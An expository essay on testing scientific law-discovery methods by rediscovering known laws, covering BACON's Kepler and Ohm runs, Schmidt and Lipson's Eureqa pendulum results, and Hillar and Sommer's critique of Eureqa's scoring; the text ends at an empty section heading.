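# Rediscovering known physical laws as a test of law extraction from neural networks

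## What a known-answer test is

A known-answer test tries a discovery method on a problem that physicists have already solved. The experimenter runs the method on data that obey a familiar law, such as the positions of the planets, and checks whether the method recovers the law. Researchers have tested law-finding programs this way since the 1970s. More recently, they have often used the test for law extraction, which means getting a general rule from a trained neural network, as a formula or a named quantity, instead of only using the network's predictions.

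These tests matter because researchers use them to argue that physicists may trust a method to find unknown laws if it recovers known ones. Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) write in *ERBench*, a benchmark for equation-finding software, that an algorithm that reliably rediscovers known laws "serves as a credible tool for discovering novel ones". In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) obtained Newton's law of gravitation from a graph network, and they offer the result as validation that their method can find unknown laws.

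Other researchers make the more modest claim that failure on such a test disqualifies a method, which does not imply that success qualifies it. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, write that nobody is likely to trust general-purpose networks with the unknown laws of novel phenomena if the networks cannot recover the simple laws of classical mechanics. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, asks that any algorithm meant for equation discovery be able to find the relations that scientists once found in noisy, imperfect data. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, doubt that success guarantees much, since the people who build such systems know what they are looking for.

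Researchers use solved problems because they can compare the extracted equation directly with the known law. Suppose instead that a program studies a poorly understood fluid and returns an equation with four terms. Nobody can look up whether four is the right number. Researchers can check whether the equation predicts new measurements, respects conservation laws and is short enough to interpret, but these checks are indirect. In *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery*, Mathevon, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 equation-discovery methods and found that 23 came with a score for recovery of the true equation and 27 with a score for predictive accuracy. They use "recovery" when the true equation is available and "discovery" when it is not, and they note that most papers presenting a new algorithm in their field assume a known target.

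Predictive accuracy alone can fail to reveal that a formula is missing a term or contains a spurious one. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of $x^2$ and $x^2 + \log x$. At $x = 100$, the square is 10,000 and the natural logarithm adds about 4.6, less than one part in two thousand. Measurement noise of a tenth of a percent would hide the extra term, which could be the scientifically interesting part. Mathevon and colleagues point out that a spurious term may cause only small errors over a short stretch of time but ruin the solution over a longer one.

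### The laws under test

Many of the known answers come from mechanics, and a few of them turn up again and again.

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described how planets move. Each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His third law ties the time $P$ that a planet takes to go round once to the size of its orbit:

$$P^2 \propto a^3,$$

where $a$ is the semi-major axis, half the longest width of the ellipse. A planet four times as far out as another takes eight times as long, since $4^3 = 64 = 8^2$. Kepler found the law by looking for patterns in the observations of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, class such laws as phenomenology: equations that fit the data but lack the principles that would explain it. They place it between the eclipse-predicting cycles of ancient astronomy, which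 had no explicit mathematical laws, and theories like Newton's, from which one can deduce specific laws.

Isaac Newton's second law says that a force $F$ gives a body of mass $m$ an acceleration $a$ (not Kepler's $a$) according to $F = ma$. To use it one also needs a force law, a formula giving the force between bodies from their masses and positions. For gravity the force law is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

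where $r$ is the distance between the two bodies and $G$ is a constant of nature. Double the distance and the force drops to a quarter, hence the name "inverse-square law".

Put the two together for a planet circling a much heavier sun of mass $M$. The planet's own mass appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves an acceleration of $GM/r^2$ towards the sun. (One consequence is that the planet's path says next to nothing about how heavy the planet is.) A body moving in a circle of radius $r$ with period $P$ has acceleration $4\pi^2 r/P^2$. Setting these equal gives

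$$P^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\,r^3,$$

which is Kepler's third law for a circular orbit, now with its constant explained.

One way to predict where a planet will be next month is to fit an ellipse to its past positions and continue the curve. Another is to use a force law to compute the current force on the planet, move it a small step, and repeat. Both give the right positions for a planet on an undisturbed orbit, but only the force law also covers a falling apple or a comet that passes the sun once and never returns.

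The remaining piece of physics is the conserved quantity, a function of a system's state that keeps its value along each trajectory. Energy is the standard example. The state of a frictionless pendulum consists of its angle $\theta$ from the vertical and its angular velocity $\omega$. For a bob of mass $m$ on a rod of length $l$, with gravitational acceleration $g$, the energy is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} m l^2 \omega^2 + m g l\,(1 - \cos\theta).$$

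At the bottom of the swing, the motion term is large and the height term is zero, and at the top the reverse is true, but their sum $E$ stays constant. A harder push gives a different value of $E$, which then stays constant too. The Hamiltonian of such a system is its energy written as a function of positions and momenta, and its derivatives give the equations of motion.

### Four results that share one name

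"Rediscovery" covers at least four different results in this literature, and each has its own method of measurement.

The weakest is predicting the data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training it to predict means repeatedly giving it part of a record, comparing its output with what came next, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. This procedure rewards only accuracy and doesn't require the network to produce a law.

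A graph network is designed to model separate things that interact. Each body is a node, and an edge joins each pair of bodies that might affect one another. In the version that Lemos and colleagues use, a small neural network called the edge function takes the properties of two bodies and the displacement between them and outputs a vector. The same edge function applies to every pair. Each node adds up the vectors arriving along its edges, and the sum determines how the body accelerates. The edge function therefore plays the role of a force law, and an experimenter can take it out and study it alone.

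A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, has much less physical structure built in. It works on a sequence of tokens, which may stand for pieces of words or, in an orbit experiment, for small ranges of a planet's coordinates. To predict the next token, the network combines the earlier ones, weighted by relevance through a mechanism called attention. The context length limits how many earlier tokens it can use. No part of the network is assigned to bodies, distances or forces, so any representation of them comes from training.

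A model can predict well without any of them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that predicts orbits well without Newton's force law. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) say that scientists would still want to ask "why" or "how" even if they had a perfect predictor.

A second result is that the network's internal activations, the numbers each layer produces as the network runs, contain the right quantity. Experimenters usually test for this with a linear probe, a method that goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They run the trained network on many inputs and record the activations $h_i$ for each one. They also use the known law to compute the true value $y_i$ of a chosen quantity, such as the force on the planet. Then, keeping the network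 fixed, they use an ordinary linear fit to find the weights $w$ that minimize $\sum_i (w \cdot h_i - y_i)^2$.

The score is usually $R^2$, the coefficient of determination:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the fitted value and $\bar{y}$ the average of the true ones. A score of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means no better than guessing the average every time. Scores near 1 can look closer together than they are: 0.9 leaves a tenth of the variation unexplained and 0.999 leaves a thousandth, a hundredfold difference. Researchers use the same score for plain predictions.

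A high probe score shows that the information is present in the network, but not whether the network uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists the method's being correlational among the standing criticisms, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still urges caution about what one may conclude from the mere presence of information. Vafa and colleagues note that several different quantities may be readable from the same activations, in which case a standard probe cannot show which of them the model uses. Liu and colleagues concede that probing also requires the experimenter to know beforehand what to look for, and that it outputs no equation. Wetzel and colleagues likewise say that verifying a concept in a network is usually easy, while discovering one without any initial idea is usually very hard.

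When most people hear that a machine rediscovered a law, they imagine it returning the right formula. Symbolic regression attempts this by searching for a short formula that fits the data closely. Many programs search by breeding formulas. Cranmer's PySR, for example, starts from random expressions built out of variables, constants and operations such as addition and division. It scores them, alters or recombines the better ones, tunes the constants, and repeats, keeping the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity. By default, complexity is the number of symbols. The core of Newton's formula, $(m_1 \times m_2)/(r \times r)$, has a complexity of seven, with four variables and three operations. With ten symbols to choose from, there are ten million strings of length seven, most of which are not valid formulas, and each symbol added to the string multiplies the number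 by ten.

The search can run on raw measurements or on the outputs of a trained network or one of its parts, such as the edge function of a graph network. In the second case, it is a form of law extraction.

Scoring the result takes some care because the same law can be written in many algebraic forms. Kahlmeyer and colleagues count a formula as recovered if its difference from or ratio to the true formula simplifies to a constant. Under this rule, an inverse-square law with the wrong value of $G$ still counts as recovered.

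In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same 118 scientific problems in two forms. In one, the model had to propose a law that predicts real held-out data, and in the other, it had to recover a hidden formula by querying a simulator. GPT-6 led on both, but its two scores were almost uncorrelated across problems (0.06). The difference between the set-ups may explain some of this, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a good fit is a reliable sign of the right formula.

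The last result is applying the law to new situations. The relevant concept is inductive bias, the kinds of function a learner tends to choose when several fit the data. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 4 could be followed by 8, if each number doubles the one before, or by 7, if the steps grow by one each time. Both rules fit the data, so a learner's answer reflects its bias. Every learner has one. Vafa and colleagues appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, by which, loosely, no learning algorithm beats another on average if any function at all could have produced the data. Some of the bias comes from the designer, as when a graph network adds up pairwise effects, and some comes from earlier training.

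To test whether a network applies a law, an experimenter takes a network trained on one task, gives it a few examples of another task governed by the same law, and checks its predictions for the remaining cases. A network with a bias towards Newtonian mechanics should need only a few true forces to predict the rest correctly. The test is needed because a network's activations may encode the force on every planet in the training set while its answers on the new task follow some other rule. A written formula hardly needs such a test, since anyone who has the inverse-square law can apply it to a new pair of stars.

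## BACON and Kepler's third law

The argument from rediscovery began with BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow developed from the late 1970s and named after Francis Bacon. BACON contains no neural network. It applies a few hand-written rules to columns of numbers. For two columns it needs only three, which Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, state roughly like this:

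- If X rises as Y rises, form the ratio X/Y and examine its values.
- If X rises as Y falls, form the product XY and examine its values.
- If a term is nearly constant, propose that it always has this value.

The program treats every term it forms like a measured quantity, so the rules can apply again to their own results.

### Kepler's law by hand

The first version, BACON.1, worked from the distances D and periods P of three imaginary planets orbiting a sun. *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data* (Miller and Banerjee, 2025) reproduces the run from *Scientific Discovery*, the 1987 book in which BACON's developers summarized the project.

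| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program forms the ratio D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. That term rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is 1 for every planet. The program then applies the third rule and concludes that D³/P² is constant, which is Kepler's third law.

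Miller and Banerjee, who rebuilt the program, count only ten possible relations in the shortest run that can reach Kepler's law. All of them multiply or divide powers of D and P, so BACON.1 has a strong inductive bias towards laws of this type. This bias helps when the law fits it. In their test on 27 data points for Ohm's law, the rebuilt BACON recovered the right form despite added noise, while PySR did so only without noise.

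The three planets obey the law perfectly because BACON's developers chose numbers that fit it. In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, Heeffer quotes their admission that the data "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly".

BACON.3 worked with realistic values for the six planets Kepler knew. It received angles, measured at the sun between the planet and a fixed star, instead of periods, and it reduced them to one slope s per planet. The slopes match the planets' motion in degrees per day (the earth's is 0.986, or 360/365), so s is 360/P. The program found that D³s² stays near 0.971. The earth's value of 0.971 needs almost no noise margin, because the slope is squared and 0.986² is 0.972. Heeffer, who expects 0.986, attributes the earth's value to a generous margin.

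BACON treats a term as constant if every value is within a set margin, given as a percentage, of the average. Schaffer (1993), in *Bivariate Scientific Function Finding in a Sampled, Real-Data Testbed*, applied BACON's rules to modern figures for five planets and found that D³/P² stayed within 0.1 percent of its average, so Kepler's law would pass even with a very small margin. The margin matters a good deal for Ohm's law because Ohm's own measurements are rougher. The slopes that BACON has to accept as constant differ from their average by up to 14.1 percent, and with a tighter margin the program does not report Ohm's relation.

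According to Schaffer, BACON's developers used a different margin for each of three real data sets, each just wide enough to produce the historical law. Miller and Banerjee similarly say that Langley considered BACON able to find a law if any one combination of settings found it. Nobody could choose the margin this way for an unknown law, so knowledge of the answer leaked into these tests through the settings.

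### From two variables to several

Most physical laws relate more than two quantities. BACON handles them by holding all but one input fixed, finding a law for that one, and then treating the constants in that law as new data. Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984), in *The Search for Regularity*, give figures for the ideal gas law. For one unit of gas at 10 degrees Celsius, pressures of 1000, 2000 and 3000 go with volumes of 2.36, 1.18 and 0.78, so pressure times volume stays near 2360. At 20 degrees the product is near 2440. One level up, the product turns out to grow linearly with temperature, and one level above that, both constants of the line grow in proportion to the amount of gas N. The result is

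$$PV = 8.32\,NT + 2271\,N = 8.32\,N\,(T + 273),$$

where P is now pressure and T is in degrees Celsius. The 273 is the offset between the Celsius scale and absolute temperature, and it comes out as the ratio of two fitted constants. (These figures come from a run of BACON.6, a later version in which the user tells the program which forms of law to consider.)

In *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, Langley (1979) reports that the program found Ohm's law, Coulomb's law and the ideal gas law as well as Kepler's, along with two results of Galileo's, one about pendulums and one about constant acceleration. BACON.4 could also introduce a numerical property for a named substance. Given the temperatures of mixtures of water, mercury and alcohol, it assigned each liquid a number that made the results consistent. This number is the liquid's specific heat. In *BACON.5*, Langley, Bradshaw and Simon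 (1981) add the conservation of momentum and Joule's version of energy conservation.

Much of the data came from formulas instead of laboratories, which is sometimes evident from the values. In Langley and Zytkow's falling-body table, which they call idealized, distance divided by time squared is always close to 9.8. If the units are metres and seconds, that is twice the true value, since a body falls about 4.9 metres in its first second.

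### BACON as an account of history

In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) argue that scientific discovery needs no special theory because it consists of the same processes as other human problem solving. They offer BACON.4 as evidence. The program is meant to explain how discoveries happened, and they stress that it received the same sorts of data as eighteenth- and nineteenth-century physicists and chemists. They also call their explanation "constructive", meaning that its processes actually make discoveries when run.

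Heeffer disputes both claims, and the most damaging evidence concerns refraction. When light passes from air into water, it bends so that the sine of the angle at which it arrives, divided by the sine of the angle at which it continues, is the same for every ray. BACON.4 rediscovered this sine law from a table that already contained the sines. A note in the 1987 book reads: "we simply told the system to examine the sines." BACON.5 instead received the lengths of two sides of a right-angled triangle, but their ratio is the sine, so this input revealed nearly as much of the law.

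No one could have measured the numbers in that table either. In Heeffer's reprint, three of the nine sines for the refracted ray are greater than 1, which is impossible. Heeffer points out that the table inverts the ratio for light entering water (0.75 instead of 1.33) and includes refraction from a vacuum, which nobody could experiment with in the early seventeenth century.

The data that scholars did have pointed to a different law. For centuries the main authority was a set of tables by Ptolemy, the second-century astronomer. For light going from air into water at 10, 20, 30 degrees and so on up to 80, Ptolemy gives refracted angles of 8, 15.5, 22.5, 29, 35, 40.5, 45.5 and 50 degrees. Each step is exactly half a degree smaller than the one before. With i for the incoming angle in tens of degrees, every entry satisfies

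$$r = \frac{33i - i^2}{4}.$$

At 80 degrees, for instance, $i = 8$ and the formula gives $(264 - 64)/4 = 50$, while the sine law gives about 48. Ptolemy's tables for air to glass and water to glass fit the same rule exactly, with 29 and 39 in place of 33.

A program that looked for the best short formula in these tables would have returned the quadratic. Heeffer argues that an early version of BACON.5, which could fit polynomials, should have found it. The pattern probably arose because ancient astronomers customarily built tables with steadily shrinking steps, so Ptolemy's figures are partly arithmetic and only partly observation. In 1604 Kepler, working from a nearly identical table by the medieval scholar Witelo, concluded that Witelo had adjusted the measurements to make them orderly. Kepler himself drew the rays and tested eleven guesses about which two line segments might keep a constant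 ratio, but all of them failed.

The historical objection is weaker for Kepler's third law. BACON.3's distances agree with those Kepler had from Tycho Brahe to within about 0.2 percent, and Heeffer accepts them as the same. Heeffer objects that Kepler's book has no table of angles like the one BACON.3 received, but this matters little because the slopes carry the same information as the periods.

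Heeffer's argument about method deserves more weight. Kepler had the necessary data for seventeen years before he first thought of the law on 8 March 1618, and he rejected it after a calculation before returning to it on 15 May. The delay is odd if the law only required someone to notice a trend in two columns. Heeffer thinks Kepler started with proportions from geometry and music and checked them against the planets, as he had done in 1599 when he calculated the sizes of the orbits from musical ratios. This is plausible, but Heeffer also concedes that nobody knows exactly how Kepler came to the idea, so the verdict that induction from data does "not at all" fit the discovery is too confident.

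Heeffer also attacks the program's claim to discover anything. The three imaginary planets fit another law perfectly:

$$P = \tfrac{11}{60}D^2 + \tfrac{17}{12}D - \tfrac{6}{10}.$$

Setting D to 1, 4 and 9 gives 1, 8 and 27. Heeffer calls this formula simpler than Kepler's and concludes that BACON.1 missed it because its designers had set up the rules to find Kepler's law. This is only partly fair, because some quadratic passes through any three such points, and this one needs three fitted constants where Kepler's law needs one. A fourth planet at distance 16 would distinguish the two formulas, since Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and the quadratic gives 69. The same rules also produced Coulomb's law and the gas law, so they weren't built for Kepler's law alone. But the example does show that the program's bias led it to Kepler's law, since the three data points fit both formulas.

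More data doesn't always remove the problem. Heeffer's example is the Titius–Bode law, an eighteenth-century formula that gives the planets' distances from the sun, in units of the earth's distance, as $0.4 + 0.3k$, where $k$ is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It fits well out to Uranus, with the dwarf planet Ceres filling a gap at $k = 8$, but fails at Neptune, where it gives 38.8 instead of about 30. Heeffer thinks a regularity becomes a physical law only when it fits into a wider theory, as Kepler's did once Newton derived it from gravitation. Heeffer's later article, *Beloften en teleurstellingen van artificiële intelligentie voor wetenschappelijke ontdekkingen*, uses BACON's record to lower expectations of law discovery with neural networks.

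### Who chose distance and period

Even with Kepler's exact figures, BACON would still have started with two columns that someone else had selected. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, consider this the central flaw. In their view, much of thinking consists of turning a confusing situation into a usable representation, and programs like BACON start after that has been done. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them. They accuse BACON's creators of hindsight for giving the program just the relevant quantities in a neat table, and argue that it works only in a world of "hand-picked, pre-structured data".

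Qin and Simon (1990), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, tested people on the same task. They gave 14 subjects the distances and periods of the planets without saying what the numbers represented, and recorded them as they looked for a law. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. Their search methods resembled BACON's rules. Qin and Simon conclude that people of ordinary intelligence (by which they mean good university students) can rediscover the law under conditions "rather similar" to Kepler's, without any special creative process.

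The experiment is good evidence that people don't need genius to find the formula once they have the two columns of data, and that BACON's rules are a fair model of how they find it. It doesn't answer the objection from Chalmers and colleagues, because the subjects received the same two columns as the program. If anything, it supports their objection, since the easier the last step is, the more of Kepler's achievement must lie in the earlier steps.

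BACON's developers had already conceded part of this. Simon and colleagues list designing experiments, inventing instruments and forming explanatory theories as separate parts of science, and the 1987 book includes a guess, which Heeffer quotes, that inducing laws from data takes up 1 to 10 percent of a scientist's time. Langley and colleagues also state a more modest aim than explaining history, which is to find methods sufficient for making such discoveries, whether or not the original scientists used them. This answers most of Heeffer's historical complaints, but it doesn't resolve the problem of the supplied sines or the chosen columns, because a method that needs those is not sufficient by itself.

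### BACON on problems its authors did not choose

In *A Proven Domain-Independent Scientific Function-Finding Algorithm*, Schaffer (1990) tested whether BACON's methods are sufficient. Schaffer objected that five reports on BACON and three similar programs mentioned only six real data sets between them, and that researchers had selected their test cases by hand. Schaffer therefore rebuilt BACON's core and fixed all the settings before collecting 100 new cases from the *Physical Review* of 1903 to 1922. In each case, a physicist had published a table of two variables and proposed a formula relating them.

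With a noise margin of 30 percent, the program proposed the physicist's formula in 33 cases, a different one in 31, and none in the rest. A stricter margin did not make it much more reliable: at 3.75 percent it was right in about 13 cases and wrong in about 10. "Right" here means agreeing with the physicist, who may have been mistaken. Schaffer gave the program the benefit of the doubt whenever several formulas passed, but nearly half of its proposals were still wrong. Schaffer regards the result as the first real evidence that such programs can work on problems their developers did not select. This seems right, since a third of the cases is a lot for a program that uses no knowledge of physics.

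BACON's term-building rules explain little of its success, though. Schaffer wrote a program that skips the search and only checks whether any of six common relations, such as y/x and xy, is constant. On 75 of the cases, it got 13 right, against about 10 for a pared-down BACON. The hard part of these problems was deciding when to accept a formula. Another program, which tested the fit more carefully and gave no answer when two formulas fitted almost equally well, matched the physicist in 31.5 of the 100 cases (Schaffer gave fractional credit), with only about 10 wrong answers.

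BACON's method for several variables was harder to test. It requires varying one quantity at a time while holding the rest fixed, and Schaffer found that physicists publishing in the journal very rarely collected data that way.

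## Eureqa and the double pendulum

BACON's method of varying one quantity at a time can't be used on a swinging pendulum, because the pendulum's angle and velocity change together. Schmidt and Lipson (2009) worked with this kind of data in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*. They recorded real laboratory devices in motion and had a program search the recordings for laws such as the conservation of energy.

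The program became known as Eureqa. According to Vanderbilt University (2011), Schmidt and Lipson, then at Cornell University, first built it to design robots without slow trial and error, and later realized it could work on scientific problems. *AI Feynman* (2019) calls their algorithm by far the most successful of the earlier methods for finding formulas, and uses Eureqa's scores as a baseline.

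Two of the devices ran on an air track, a rail on which carts slide with little friction. One had a single cart between two springs, and the other had two carts and three springs. The third was a pendulum, and the fourth was a double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs from the end of the first. At high energies the double pendulum's motion is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start soon lead to very different swings.

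Eureqa evolves formulas much as PySR does. It kept 2,048 of them at a time, built from the measured variables, constants, addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine. But a PySR user normally names a column of data to predict, and here there was no such column because nobody had measured the energy. The program instead had to find a formula that relates the measured variables to one another.

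### Why constancy is not enough

Searching for a formula whose value stays the same throughout the recording is not enough to find a physical law, because countless formulas do this without having any connection to the device. For example, $\sin^2 x + \cos^2 x$ is always 1, and $4.56 + 1/(100 + x^2)$ hardly changes while $x$ is small.

Schmidt and Lipson (2010), in *Symbolic Regression of Implicit Equations*, describe several failed attempts to keep such formulas out. When they checked whether a formula simplified to zero, the search came up with identities too complicated for the check to recognize. When they rewarded formulas for being non-zero away from the data, it came up with ones like $1/(1+x^2)$, which are close to zero over most of the data anyway. (Neural-network methods for finding conserved quantities run into the same problem.)

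Their solution was to compare rates of change. Suppose $f$ depends on a cart's position $x$ and velocity $v$. If $f$ stays constant, the effects of small changes in $x$ and $v$ must cancel, so

$$\frac{dx}{dv} = -\,\frac{\partial f/\partial v}{\partial f/\partial x}.$$

The left side comes from the recording and the right side from the candidate formula. The score is the average of $-\log(1 + |\text{difference}|)$ over all data points, so the best possible score is zero.

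If a cart's energy is $\tfrac12 v^2 + 3x^2$, its position changes at the rate $v$ and its velocity at the rate $-6x$, so the recorded ratio is $-v/(6x)$. The energy formula gives the same ratio. A wrong formula such as $\tfrac12 v^2 + x^2$ gives $-v/(2x)$ and scores badly. The trivial formulas also fail, because the ratio is zero divided by zero for $\sin^2 x + \cos^2 x$ and always zero for $4.56 + 1/(100+x^2)$.

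Given points on a circle, the improved program found the circle's equation in under a minute in all 20 trials. The direct methods failed in all 20 of their hour-long trials.

### What the search recovered

Schmidt and Lipson were interested in the Lagrangian as well as the energy. For these devices, the Lagrangian is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, whereas the energy is their sum. The Lagrangian isn't conserved, but the equations of motion follow from it.

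| Device | Data supplied | Law returned |
|---|---|---|
| One cart | position, velocity | energy, Lagrangian |
| One cart | the same, plus acceleration | equation of motion |
| Two carts | positions, velocities | energy, Lagrangian |
| Pendulum | position only | equation of a circle |
| Pendulum | angle, angular velocity | energy, Lagrangian |
| Pendulum | the same, plus angular acceleration | equation of motion |
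| Double pendulum | angles, angular velocities | energy |

The formula for the double pendulum was

$$k_1\omega_1^2 + k_2\omega_2^2 + k_3\,\omega_1\omega_2\cos(\theta_1-\theta_2) - k_4\cos\theta_1 - k_5\cos\theta_2,$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the angles of the two arms, $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are their angular velocities, and the $k$'s are constants. The first three terms are the kinetic energy and the last two come from gravity. The search took 30 to 40 hours on 32 processor cores, or seven to eight when it started with terms from the laws of the simpler devices.

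To find out what the constants stood for, Schmidt and Lipson simulated 100 double pendulums with random masses and lengths, refitted the formula to each, and searched for formulas for the constants. The search turned up the number 19.6, twice the gravitational acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared.

This is a much harder test than any that BACON passed, because the data came from real devices, with friction and measurement noise, and the formula has five terms in four variables. The search also worked when some functions were unavailable. Without the cosine, it wrote the single pendulum's energy using a shifted sine. Without the sine as well, it returned $\omega^2 + 9.71\,\theta^2 - 0.70\,\theta^4$. This is a reasonable approximation, since the exact energy contains $-19.6\cos\theta$, whose series expansion has coefficients 9.8 for $\theta^2$ and $-0.82$ for $\theta^4$.

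### The claim of no prior knowledge

Schmidt and Lipson write that the algorithm found these laws "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". This is true of the program's starting formulas, which were random unless the researchers seeded the search, but not of the experiment as a whole.

The cameras recorded the positions of infrared markers in three dimensions. As the *Supporting Online Material for Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009) explains, Schmidt and Lipson projected the markers on the double pendulum onto the plane of its swing, calculated the angle of each arm, and then computed the velocities. The search therefore began with two angles and two angular velocities, the variables a physics textbook would use, so the objection that Chalmers and colleagues raised against BACON applies here too.

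Schmidt and Lipson acknowledge that supplying velocities biases the search towards energy laws, and that supplying accelerations biases it towards forces and equations of motion.

The formula the program found also depended on which recordings it was given. With only high-energy, chaotic swings of the double pendulum, it returned conservation of angular momentum, which is roughly right when the arms move so fast that gravity hardly matters. With only slow swings, it returned small-angle approximations. When Schmidt and Lipson combined the two kinds of data, it found the exact energy. Someone studying an unknown system might well have accepted one of the approximate formulas.

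Schmidt and Lipson also made the final selection themselves, by inspecting the roughly ten formulas of different lengths that each run returned. Accuracy tends to jump at a certain length and then barely improve, so they looked for the formula at the jump, which they report was an exact law in all their experiments. Unlike BACON's noise margins, this rule doesn't require knowing the law in advance.

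### A score that every formula passes

The most serious criticism comes from Hillar and Sommer (2012), who prove in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"* that the published scoring method for more than two variables gives every formula the same score.

With more than two variables, changing one may also change others. Schmidt and Lipson therefore treat certain variables as interdependent and add a term for the indirect effect. For an interdependent pair $x$ and $y$, the total effects on $f$ of changing $x$ and of changing $y$ are then

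$$D_x = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{dy}{dx}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}, \qquad D_y = \frac{dx}{dy}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial y},$$

with $dx/dy$ and $dy/dx$ taken from the recording. They then compare the ratio of $D_y$ to $D_x$ with the recorded $dx/dy$.

The proof takes one line. Multiply the first expression by $dx/dy$ and it turns into the second:

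$$\frac{dx}{dy}\,D_x = \frac{dx}{dy}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial y} = D_y.$$

So the ratio always equals $dx/dy$, whatever $f$ is, because the extra terms already contain the recorded value. The sum $\theta_1 + \theta_2$, which is not conserved, therefore gets the same perfect score of zero as the energy of the double pendulum.

Schmidt and Lipson had already done this calculation without noticing the problem. In their supplement, they work through the double pendulum's energy, using the two angles as the pair, and show that the terms cancel to leave the recorded ratio. They present this as confirmation that the energy formula is correct. Hillar and Sommer also computed the published score on the motion-tracking data for the single cart, and it was flat, as expected from the proof.

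### Which score the program probably used

A search guided by a flat score would return random formulas, and this one didn't. Hillar and Sommer conclude that Schmidt and Lipson must have used a different score from the one they published. Their best guess is that it used ordinary partial derivatives and rewarded formulas for which

$$\frac{\partial f/\partial y}{\partial f/\partial x} \pm \frac{dx/dt}{dy/dt}$$

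is close to zero for some pair of variables. On the single-cart data, this score was best at the same formula, $\tfrac12 v^2 + 3x^2$, as a score that Hillar and Sommer had built directly from Hamilton's equations.

The sign determines which law comes out. Let $y$ be the velocity $v$ of the coordinate $x$. With a plus sign, the expression is zero when

$$\frac{dv}{dt}\frac{\partial f}{\partial v} + v\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = 0.$$

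Under Hamilton's equations, position $x$ changes at the rate $\partial H/\partial p$ and momentum $p$ at the rate $-\partial H/\partial x$, where $H$ is the Hamiltonian. For a body of unit mass, momentum equals velocity, so the two terms cancel when $f$ is $H$, $H^2$ or any other smooth function of $H$. Hillar and Sommer suggest that the search returned $H$ itself because it favoured short formulas.

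With a minus sign, the two terms have to be equal. Putting in the Lagrangian $\tfrac12 mv^2 - V(x)$, where $V$ is the potential energy, gives

$$m\frac{dv}{dt} = -\frac{dV}{dx},$$

which is Newton's second law, with the force given by the slope of the potential. Hillar and Sommer conclude that the score itself contained classical mechanics, and that the claim of no prior knowledge therefore appears to be false.

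This criticism is a little harsh in the plus-sign case. For a single cart, the plus-sign equation only requires that $f$ stay constant as the cart moves, which is true of a conserved quantity in any field. The minus sign is harder to defend, because someone who knew no mechanics would have no reason to look for a function whose two parts change in this way. The supplement confirms that Schmidt and Lipson changed the signs "to vary the types of law equations we search for", so the score in those runs included knowledge of the answer.

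Hillar and Sommer also use their reconstruction to explain a gap in the results. The minus-sign equation works for a Lagrangian only if the kinetic energy is a plain sum of squared velocities, as it is for the carts. The double pendulum's kinetic energy also contains the term $\omega_1\omega_2\cos(\theta_1-\theta_2)$, which mixes the two velocities and depends on the angles. Its Lagrangian therefore doesn't satisfy the equation, and this is perhaps why the search found the double pendulum's energy but not its Lagrangian. (A caption in the supplement calls the formula it found both the Hamiltonian and the Lagrangian. It can't be both, since the gravity terms have opposite signs in the two.)

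The reconstruction explains why the search missed the Lagrangian but not why it found the energy, because the mixed term causes the same problem for both. Hamilton's equations use momenta, and in a double pendulum the momentum of each arm depends on the velocities of both arms. The program had only velocities, and in those variables the energy doesn't satisfy the plus-sign equation either.

Another reading of the supplement accounts for both. It says that four variables form two interdependent pairs, and it mentions trying "different choices of dependent pairs". Suppose the angles form one pair and the velocities the other, and the score compares a variable from the first pair with one from the second. The proof of flatness no longer applies, and for any conserved $f$

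$$\frac{D_{\omega_1}}{D_{\theta_1}} = -\frac{d\theta_1}{d\omega_1}.$$

The double pendulum's energy passes this test, while its Lagrangian fails with either sign. If the program computed this, the worked example in the supplement happens to show the only useless kind of comparison. It is unclear from the published description whether the program did.

### After the comment

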